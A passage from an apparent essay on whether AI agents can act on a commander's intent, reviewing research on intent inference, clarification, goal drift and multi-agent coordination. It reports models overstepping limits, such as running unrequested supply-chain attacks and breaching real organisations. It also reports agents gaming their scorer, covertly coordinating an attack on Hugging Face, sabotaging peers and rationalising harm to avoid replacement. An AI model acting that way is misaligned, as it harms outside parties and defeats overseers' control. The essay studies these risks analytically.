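No published test of agents appears to be anything like the battalion experiment. The evidence on whether agents can act on intent comes mostly from civilian tasks such as phone settings, office chores, software repairs and simulated share trading. To act on intent, an agent has to work out what its instructions leave unsaid, ask when it can't, and keep to the purpose over a long task. Researchers have tested each of these abilities separately.

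### Working out what the user wants

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone, each with requirements that the user never mentioned. For instance, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should spare active projects and files with no backup. The agent could discover every requirement by looking around the phone, and it passed a task only if it met all of them. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks, though it met 73% of the individual criteria on average.

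Agents would probably do better on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. They also did not let agents ask questions. Their analysis of the failures is more useful than the pass rate. They examined 156 runs in which an agent met some criteria but missed others it could have discovered. Agents acted without checking the calendar or the current settings, switched on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary. Many of these agents could probably have explained why a backup matters, but they didn't look for one. Several of the company commanders who missed their superior's intent had likewise not consulted it.

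Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Later models have since replaced most of those tested, but they may not be better at this skill.

Having an agent infer intent as a separate step seems to help a little. *AURA* (2026) describes an agent that does this to work out what the user needs. On 100 questions written to hide the real need behind a literal request, the agent scored 0.80 out of 1 for meeting that need. A version without the extra step scored 0.73, and a version that took the question literally scored 0.22. Most of the gain over the literal version therefore came without the extra step.

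A smaller comparison in *AURA* is closer to a commander stating intent. On 25 questions, the agent scored 0.86 when told the user's true intent and 0.80 when it had to infer it. With so few questions, and another language model doing the scoring, the difference could easily be chance.

### Asking when the instructions are unclear

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for clarification when their instructions are incomplete, as a lieutenant can ask a colonel what he wants. The study took tasks that agents could complete and removed the goal, a constraint, the source of the data or some background knowledge from the instructions. On 100 tasks that required software tools, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 47%, where success meant completing the task at least once in three attempts. The rate recovered to 78% when the agent could ask a simulated user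 questions.

The drop is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that leading models could complete, and half of the shortened versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial. But the simulated user would have given the missing information to any agent that asked, and Opus still failed more than a fifth of the tasks.

Vague wording, such as Lord Raglan's "the guns", may do more harm than leaving a detail out. When the researchers replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

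Agents also ask fewer questions when they are told the user is busy. In 300 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user sitting beside it, waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. On a measure of partial progress, the benefit from asking fell from about 26 percentage points to 17. A commander who tells agents not to bother him should probably expect similar drops.

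Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026) used 84 of these shortened tasks to measure how long an answer stays useful. They supplied the missing information partway through, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table gives the results for tool-use tasks with the goal removed.

| When the agent learned the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 |
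| 10% of the way through | 0.78 |
| 30% of the way through | 0.50 |
| 50% of the way through | 0.44 |
| 70% of the way through | 0.39 |
| Never | 0.40 |

Each figure is based on few cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because an agent's early choices depend on the goal and its later work builds on those choices. Learning which data to use remained somewhat helpful until about halfway.

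In 300 further sessions of simulated office work, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude's came 50% of the way through. If the tool-use results apply to office work, learning the goal that late would have helped little. An agent in the field might also have lost its radio link by then and been unable to ask.

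Some gaps in instructions become apparent only once work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with several pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. When everything was clarified in advance, four leading models completed between 86% and 91% of the database tasks. When the models had to decide for themselves when to ask for clarification, the best completed about 39% of the database tasks and about one in ten of the programming tasks.

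The scoring is strict because an agent must resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent that noticed each of four independent gaps 80% of the time would notice all four in 41% of attempts. Even so, the models missed many gaps, and none found more than half of those in the programming tasks.

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task and the chance to ask questions. Detection of contradictions fell least, probably because they were often visible in the instructions themselves. If military tasks are similar, a back-brief may catch an order that contradicts itself but miss much of what the agent will need to know while carrying it out.

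Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with rewards for noticing gaps and asking relevant questions. The trained model completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

In these experiments, a "goal" is what the agent has to produce, such as a summary for a particular reader. A commander's intent also includes the reason for wanting it. The researchers did not test whether an agent that knew the reason could work out for itself what its instructions left out, as subordinates are expected to do under mission command.

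### Holding a goal over a long task

An agent may understand its purpose at the start and gradually lose it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated stock market. Each agent had one stated goal, such as maximising profit, while other pressures pushed it towards a conflicting one, such as reducing emissions. All the agents tested drifted to some degree.

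*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Its drift score is 0 when all the money is in shares that serve the stated goal and 1 when it is all in shares that serve the opposing one. The newer models stayed at or very near 0 over 30 steps of pressure, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over work that had already gone wrong. Several continued to drift when given the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal, and GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt specified that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve the goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

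Some models also failed to switch to a new goal. In another set of runs, the researchers rewrote the standing instructions after 15 of the 25 steps, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its standard version and Qwen3-235B consistently carried on as before. A commander who changed the intent during an operation would have to make sure the agents had adopted the new one.

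These experiments count any departure from the stated goal as a failure, which is not quite what a commander wants. In a second setting, an emergency room, the agent's goal was to put insured patients first, while patients' deaths and messages from administrators pushed it to treat the sickest first. The researchers scored an agent that switched to treating the sickest first as drifting, but many officers would rather command that agent than one that kept to the insurance rule. Disciplined initiative sometimes requires leaving a task, and an experiment that gives the agent a goal without a reason can't distinguish such initiative from losing track of the goal.

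### Teaching reasons and teaching rules

Mission command assumes that people who know the reason for an order will act better when the order no longer fits the situation. Researchers working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tested a similar idea by changing what models learn in training.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, wrote three versions of a guide to good behaviour, all with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the reasons behind them, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to make it as long as the second. They trained each Qwen model on documents discussing one version, and then on example conversations that followed it.

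Each model then faced an unfamiliar situation. While working as an email agent in a fictional company, it discovered that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secrets. Models trained on rules with either reasons or subrules added behaved better than models trained on the rules alone.

Reasons worked best against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. With the rules alone, this happened 20% of the time in one model and 6% in the other. Adding subrules reduced it to 12% and 2%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2% and 0%. This is probably the most direct support for the doctrine's assumption from any test of language models. The subrules helped too, which gives some support to the case for more detailed limits.

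In a simpler experiment, the same researchers trained two copies of a small model on different documents, then on identical preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The explanation determined what each copy learned from the same examples, so a careless explanation could presumably affect behavior as widely as a good one.

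Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to act unethically reduced its rate of misconduct in similar situations only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also discussed its values and reasons. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. The researchers used extra instructions to generate the examples with reasons, so those examples may also have been better in other ways.

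In both experiments, the models learned lasting reasons for generally good conduct over a long course of training. A commander's intent is a few sentences long, applies to one operation and may change the next day. Reasons given this way may have much less effect, particularly on models that keep pursuing an old goal after their instructions change.

### Two military trials

Some military trials have given language models realistic orders and scenarios. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the US Army Command and General Staff College, describes one. Fourteen students did mission analysis, in which a staff works out what an order from higher headquarters requires, including tasks it implies but doesn't state. Two other students did the same work with agents, which received the order, its annexes, army doctrine and the commander's guidance.

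The 14 students took about five hours. The pair with agents took two hours, including one to set up the agents. Small Wars Journal rates the agents' briefing as 60% equivalent to the students', or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. The agents stated the problem and the mission more clearly and concisely than the students did. But their briefing left out some elements, such as risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions.

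The comparison had only one team on each side, so it can't separate the effect of the agents from the skill of the people. The rating also measures similarity to the students' work, so a better answer could get a lower rating. The article doesn't identify the raters. The missing risk assessments are a modest example of a failure to follow implicit intent, because a trained staff would normally include them without being told.

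Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report less favourable experiences from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, officers playing a Pacific wargame asked a system running GPT-4o for a plan. The plan did not account for resource limits, but it looked sound and the team adopted it. When the players recognised the problem half an hour into the game, one of them still answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

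In the other exercise, students had to respond to a Chinese cyber-attack, and the model did not raise the question of Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about unprecedented situations. The exercise is weak support for so broad a claim, since the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the students missed it too. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The wargame is more worrying as evidence about officers. Its players trusted a plan because a machine had produced it, but a back-brief works only if the commander examines the plan.

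Neither trial tested what an agent would do once its order no longer fit the situation. None of the civilian experiments gave agents a doctrinal intent statement. The order at the Command and General Staff College may have contained one, as army orders usually do, but the exercise ended with the briefing.

### Actions outside the task

In most of these experiments, agents failed by doing too little or by guessing wrongly. During 2026, testers also reported agents taking unauthorised actions. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. If a unit ran such agents ten times a day and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action each day would be 57%.

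The institute reported a higher rate in September for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The testers switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and ran every test in simulation. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, reaching them through software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3%. The newer model may have attempted such attacks more often, but it may also have succeeded in more of its attempts.

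Later in September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a similar problem with the next version. OpenAI dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Nichols notes that the models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

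An agent can act out of scope because it misunderstands its purpose. It might take an instruction to test a network's defences as permission to attack everything connected to it. Stating clearly why the commander wants the test and what must not happen could well prevent this.

An agent can also understand the purpose and disregard it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the models that reinterpreted safety rules to justify harm came close to this. A longer statement of intent might give such an agent more to reinterpret. Better training, or limits enforced by software outside the model, would be a more plausible remedy.

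In Anthropic's evaluations, the models had false beliefs about their situation. A model that believed it had no internet access had some reason to treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise. It could have understood the purpose of the evaluation and still done harm. A careful agent might have noticed that the systems looked real and stopped to ask, but a better statement of purpose alone would not have corrected the mistake. An agent in a military operation could make a similar mistake if headquarters sent it an outdated map.

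Testers cannot distinguish between these causes from the rates in the UK tests alone. They would also need to establish what the agent had been told, what it had seen and what it took its task to be when it acted.

### Longer tasks and uneven results

Agents can now do much more before they need help. According to Nichols, models in 2023 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes. That has since risen at least 240-fold, to more than 16 hours, the longest that METR can measure reliably. An even chance of success is still far too low for most military tasks, and the original instructions are more likely to become outdated during a longer task.

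METR's individual results are also very uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes an expert 30 hours, but it twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. It did very well at writing software exploits but could not solve a codebreaking problem. These results support Nichols's view that commanders should check an agent's record on each kind of task. But even a perfect record in robotics would be little evidence that an agent can tell what its commander wants.

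### A test that includes the intent

Comparing officers' and agents' answers to the same unforeseen events would measure their judgment, but researchers would have to let agents act to find out whether they keep to a purpose. They could run a simulated mission many times with different versions of the order. One version would give only the task, another would add a statement of intent, and a third would instead add detailed rules as long as that statement, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Partway through each run, an event would make the task impossible or pointless.

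The most informative test would change the purpose while keeping the task the same. Suppose an agent has to hold a bridge, either so that a neighbouring unit can withdraw across it or so that the division can attack across it two days later. If the neighbouring unit gets away early, an agent with the first purpose could reasonably give up the bridge, but one with the second should keep holding it. An agent that did the same thing in both cases would not be using the intent, even if it could repeat it correctly.

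Some runs should require the agent to leave its task, some to continue under pressure, and some to stop and ask. An agent that always stopped would never exceed its authority but would be useless, so researchers should measure both task success and out-of-scope actions. They should cut the communications link in some runs and supply a false report in others. Recording exactly what information the agent had at each point would help them tell whether an error came from misunderstanding or from false information.

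The experiment would need about 550 runs with a statement of intent and 550 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the statement had halved the rate of out-of-scope runs from 8% to 4%. Even if 300 runs produced no out-of-scope actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Runs in these numbers are practical in simulation but would be very difficult to complete in field exercises.

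A good result would still apply only partly to real operations. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them that agents weaken. One is that the system in service is the one that was tested, but an agent's memory can make that untrue. An agent that chooses its own sources may also encounter information that no tester anticipated.

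Richard and colleagues think testing can support narrower claims as methods mature, such as how an agent behaves within a defined mission and how much its behaviour varies between runs. They also want forces to monitor agents in service and set expiry dates for test results. An army might therefore certify one version of an agent to deliver fuel in one district for a month, and then test it again. This is sensible, but a commander's intent is meant for situations that nobody planned for, and those are the most likely to fall outside what the army certified.

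## Whether a shared intent reunites judgment divided among agents

An agent that kept perfectly to its purpose could still contribute to a bad decision if it saw only part of the situation. In many proposed military systems, an orchestrator would split a goal into tasks for several agents and combine the results. Giving every agent the same commander's intent would give them a common purpose, but it would not ensure that any of them saw enough to judge whether the whole operation served that purpose.

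### The bridge, divided among four agents

In the earlier bridge example, the commander must delay an enemy column while civilians are crossing. Suppose one agent counts vehicles in drone video, another ranks targets, a third matches weapons to targets, and a fourth checks each strike against a list of protected sites. The video shows forty buses and cars full of families on the bridge, but the counting agent reports only forty vehicles, so the ranking agent puts the bridge at the top of its list. The weapons agent picks a missile that can destroy it. The checking agent finds no hospital or school nearby and approves the strike, which will kill the families even though every agent did its task correctly.

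Now suppose all four agents know the full intent, which is to delay the column until a neighbouring unit has withdrawn and to keep the crossing open for civilians. The ranking agent now has a reason to find out who is in the vehicles, but it still sees only a number. It could ask, though agents tested on incomplete instructions often didn't. The counting agent is better placed to prevent the strike, because it has the video and might recognise that the commander would want to know about the families.

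An intent statement supplies a missing purpose, and it may prompt agents to pass on information they would otherwise leave out. It can't supply a fact that nobody reports, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for judging the strike as a whole. Even if the checking agent knew the intent and saw the video, it could still approve the strike, because its only job is to compare a location with a list.

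### Groups with one goal and scattered facts

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1980s, using "hidden profile" tasks. In these tasks, each member of a group holds facts that the others lack. The facts known to everyone favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the rest.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents 65 tasks in which no agent started with all the evidence, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents choose a place of safety from a hill, a town and a city. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. Only one knows that a dam is about to release water into the river below the bridge to the city. Two others each hold half of the evidence that a burning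 truck blocks the tunnel to the town.

Across 15 models, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents in each group faced the same decision and had no conflicting goals, so the lack of a common purpose can't explain the gap. The researchers changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| Change to the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
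|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have said | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent discloses everything it knows at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but they didn't share facts unprompted. Asking them to share was less effective than forcing them to. In a separate comparison on three tasks, an instruction to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to only 46.7%.

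These tasks make groups look worse than they would on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues generated most of them automatically and kept those that agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. Sharing everything is easy when each agent has only a few facts. An agent watching hours of drone video has to choose what to report, and knowing the commander's purpose could help it choose. Li and colleagues did not test this, because they did not compare groups that knew the reason for the decision with groups that didn't.

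Human groups have the same weakness. On three of the tasks, they got 38.5% right after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which human groups spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one member had. A human staff would therefore also need to be organised to bring out facts that only one member has.

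The newest models may be better at this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other Claude models were right between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If other developers can match Mythos 5, much of this problem could disappear for small groups. It may be harder to solve for larger groups. In Li and colleagues' experiments, discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven, though the larger groups faced only five tasks each.

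### What changes as orders are passed on

A fact can also lose its force on the way to the right agent. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied office tasks in which one agent reviewed a request and found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. Another agent then received the finding in a written note and decided what to do. The reviewer identified the problem correctly in all 1,296 cases.

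The acting agent never took a forbidden action when the note passed on the finding intact. When the note left responsibility for the missing approval for later, the requirement was no longer binding in 76.7% of cases, and the agent took a forbidden action in 60.8%. The note often still mentioned the approval, but as a formality to complete later. The same could happen at the bridge if "do not strike until the bridge is clear" became "civilians reported in the area".

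The rates probably overstate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately had the notes written under conditions likely to weaken the requirement. They also told the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. Their repairs are more informative. In one comparison, adding an explicit stop label to the note cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, but adding only the unmet requirement left them at 73.4%. The agents needed to be told both that the requirement was unmet and that they therefore had to stop. This supports the case for building limits into the software, at least for the few conditions that must never be reduced to advice.

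Sun and colleagues also left some damaged notes as they were and told the acting agent to check its authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. A check just before the action can evidently work, but the note would still be damaged for any other agent that relied on it.

Plain facts seem to survive better. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had a chain of agents rewrite a 12-fact brief six times, with each agent seeing only the previous version. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested, while a small model preserved between 61% and 82%. But a wrong name that Zeng inserted into the small model's chains also survived to the end in 83–100% of them, depending on the format.

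Zeng contrasts these results with another study, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. He attributes the difference to the task, since his agents only had to copy the content faithfully, while those in the other study had to transform it. Passing down military orders is closer to the second task, because each headquarters turns the order it receives into more specific orders for the units below.

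*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for how such losses could add up. If each hand-over loses a share ε of the remaining intent, the share of the original intent lost after k hand-overs is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. At an assumed loss of 3% per hand-over, five hand-overs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. These figures are hypothetical, and Zeng's strong model didn't follow the pattern, since most of its small loss came at the first rewriting.

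The formula suggests an easy precaution, which is to send the commander's original words to every agent so that k never exceeds one. This is probably the clearest practical benefit of a shared intent. An agent that received both the original purpose and a task several steps removed from it could at least notice a conflict between them. It might still misunderstand the purpose, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that standard designs have no step in which the receiver confirms what the sender meant. Engineers could add this step as a back-brief between agents.

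### How much to divide, and how much to explain

Some tasks go worse if they are divided at all. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, keeping the tools and computing budgets equal. Teams gained the most on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. A centrally coordinated team did 80.8% better than a single agent on that task. On a planning task in which each step limited the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

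Structure also affected how mistakes spread. By the researchers' measure, teams of agents that worked separately multiplied errors by 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator multiplied them by 4.4, because the coordinator caught some before combining the results. The exact numbers may not carry over to military work, and the researchers' statistical model, which includes these error measures, explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. But the results suggest that a commander should ask whether to split a decision before asking how to reunite it. At the bridge, one agent may be enough if it can take in both the video and the target list.

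Where agents do divide the work, developers have found that they need fairly detailed instructions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that assigns searches to subagents and at first gave them short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The developers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

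This is closer to detailed command than to mission command. Most of the missing detail concerned which agent would cover what, and a statement of purpose doesn't specify that, however well the agents understand it. The developers found that the best prompts set out how to divide and approach the work rather than giving strict instructions, so they did leave the agents some freedom. They used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may need less help. Their system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions, but they considered teams of agents a poor fit for tasks in which every agent needs the same context or depends heavily on the others.

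In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, the agents had no common purpose. The researchers told three copies of the same model to convert one program into three different programming languages, without telling any of them about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With two older models, most runs ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement.

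A statement of what the program's owner wanted would probably have prevented these fights, or at least shown the agents that their orders conflicted. The experiment didn't test this. Appointing a leader doesn't help much if the leader can't tell good work from bad. In a different experiment, where agents built a computer game together, making one agent chief executive had little effect, and the games were poor.

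### When every agent makes the same mistake

Agents that share an intent can also share a misreading of it. Suppose each of five agents reads the intent correctly 90% of the time. The table compares three ways their mistakes might be related, using illustrative numbers. In the last row, half of each agent's mistakes are common to all five.

| How the agents' mistakes are related | All five right | At least three right | All five wrong |
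|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | 99% | 0.001% |
| Always the same | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Half shared, half independent | 72% | 95% | 5% |

The best row depends on what the agents are doing. If each of the five has a different part of the job and one misreading ruins the result, agents that always agree succeed 90% of the time, compared with 59% for independent agents. If the agents compare their readings and follow the majority, independent agents do better, because the others usually outvote a mistaken one. Voting doesn't help agents that always agree, since they all make the same mistakes.

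A force could try to get both advantages by running one model in the agents that carry out the mission and another in those that check their work. It would have to test how much the two models' mistakes differ, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may misunderstand the same phrase in the same way.

Copies of one model can make very similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at once, 18 independently chose the same name for their first version of the code. The researchers expect agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different information and come from different developers. But giving them all one statement of intent removes some of that variety. If the statement is as ambiguous as Lord Raglan's order about "the guns", the whole force may misread it in the same way and go to the wrong target.

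### Agents with a purpose nobody gave them

In July 2026 a large group of agents cooperated on a purpose of their own. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

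The agents mainly wanted to deceive the program that scored their test. Unintended faults in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, so these agents had a common interest in finding a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. One agent acted much like an orchestrator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. When METR examined 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. The group developed signals for "hold", "veto" and "stop", and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

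This resembles mission command in form. The agents had a common aim, divided the work and took initiative, though they also got in one another's way. But their aim rested on the mistaken belief that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer by the intended route, and much of their effort went into defeating that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores. Hundreds of agents can evidently pursue a shared purpose without any of them establishing that it makes sense.

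Many also recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. A few agents refused to take part, but that didn't stop the rest. OpenAI describes one agent that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A soldier would want to know whether the sender had the authority to give that order. A force that shares intent among agents would need to make them verify who issued it, or a goal from another agent could displace the commander's.

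The conditions were unusual because the main model was an internal research system running with reduced safeguards on a test that rewarded hacking. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software from its normal product could cut the rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. METR had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read the records. A commander can't estimate from this how often military agents would do the same, but he has reason to monitor communication between agents, since each agent's task may look ordinary while the group is doing something else.

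### A shared picture, an integrating agent or a human staff

Giving every agent the same picture of the situation is the most direct remedy for missing information. The ranking agent would have had the information about the families if it had received the video, or if the report format had included a field for who was in the vehicles. Forced disclosure worked in the hidden-profile tasks because it also supplied missing information. A battlefield produces too much data for every agent to process all of it, so something has to condense it.

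Davidovic describes how a language model might do this by writing a short account of the context for the agents that process each sensor's data. An agent told that the force is tracking trucks in a remote area could work out that two different speed readings probably come from the same truck. But a mistake in the account could mislead all the agents. If it described the traffic at the bridge as an enemy convoy, each agent might interpret the buses as part of that convoy.

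An integrating agent could instead take responsibility for the whole judgment. Central coordination reduced the spread of errors in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. In the hidden-profile tasks, however, the summarising agent helped GPT-4.1 only a little, because it could repeat only what the others had already said. An integrating agent would therefore need to question the others and look at the original video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that at least one agent in a chain check its information against an independent source, since a monitor that is itself an agent also needs monitoring. A capable integrating agent might well have saved the families, but Davidovic's objection would still apply, because no person would have judged the strike.

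The remaining possibility is to keep people in that role and use agents to support them. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three designs for a military staff with AI agents: Networked, Relational and Adaptive. They judge the Adaptive design the most effective and resilient. People would verify the agents' recommendations and take over if the networks failed.

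Jensen explains the Adaptive design in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. Officers and agents would continuously revise plans together, and the agents would give the commander several options to consider and refine instead of a single finished plan. His team tested the design with several AI models in scenarios of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a missile campaign against it and an invasion, and found that it did better than the alternatives each time.

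This is encouraging for the general idea, since repeated revision gives people more chances to notice what a plan has left out. But a comparison using AI models can't show whether officers under pressure would notice such gaps. The Pentagon's AI office supported the study, and Strohmeyer works on agentic warfare at the AI company Scale AI, so independent trials would be useful. Jensen himself warns that many users without suitable training rely on a model instead of thinking for themselves.

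Jensen and Strohmeyer want much smaller staffs, because large headquarters are slow and easy for an enemy to find and attack. Fewer officers would mean fewer hand-overs between people, which should make judgment less divided among them. But each officer would have more to judge and would depend more on what the agents chose to report.

At the bridge, a force could make one officer responsible for asking whether the strike still served the commander's purpose. She would need the authority to stop it, a few minutes to think, and access to the video or a report that mentioned the families. If she received only a count of forty vehicles, a target ranking and a completed check of protected sites, she would have no more information than the ranking agent had, and she would probably approve the strike. A force couldn't assign an officer to every decision in this way, but it could do so for those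 that are hard to undo.
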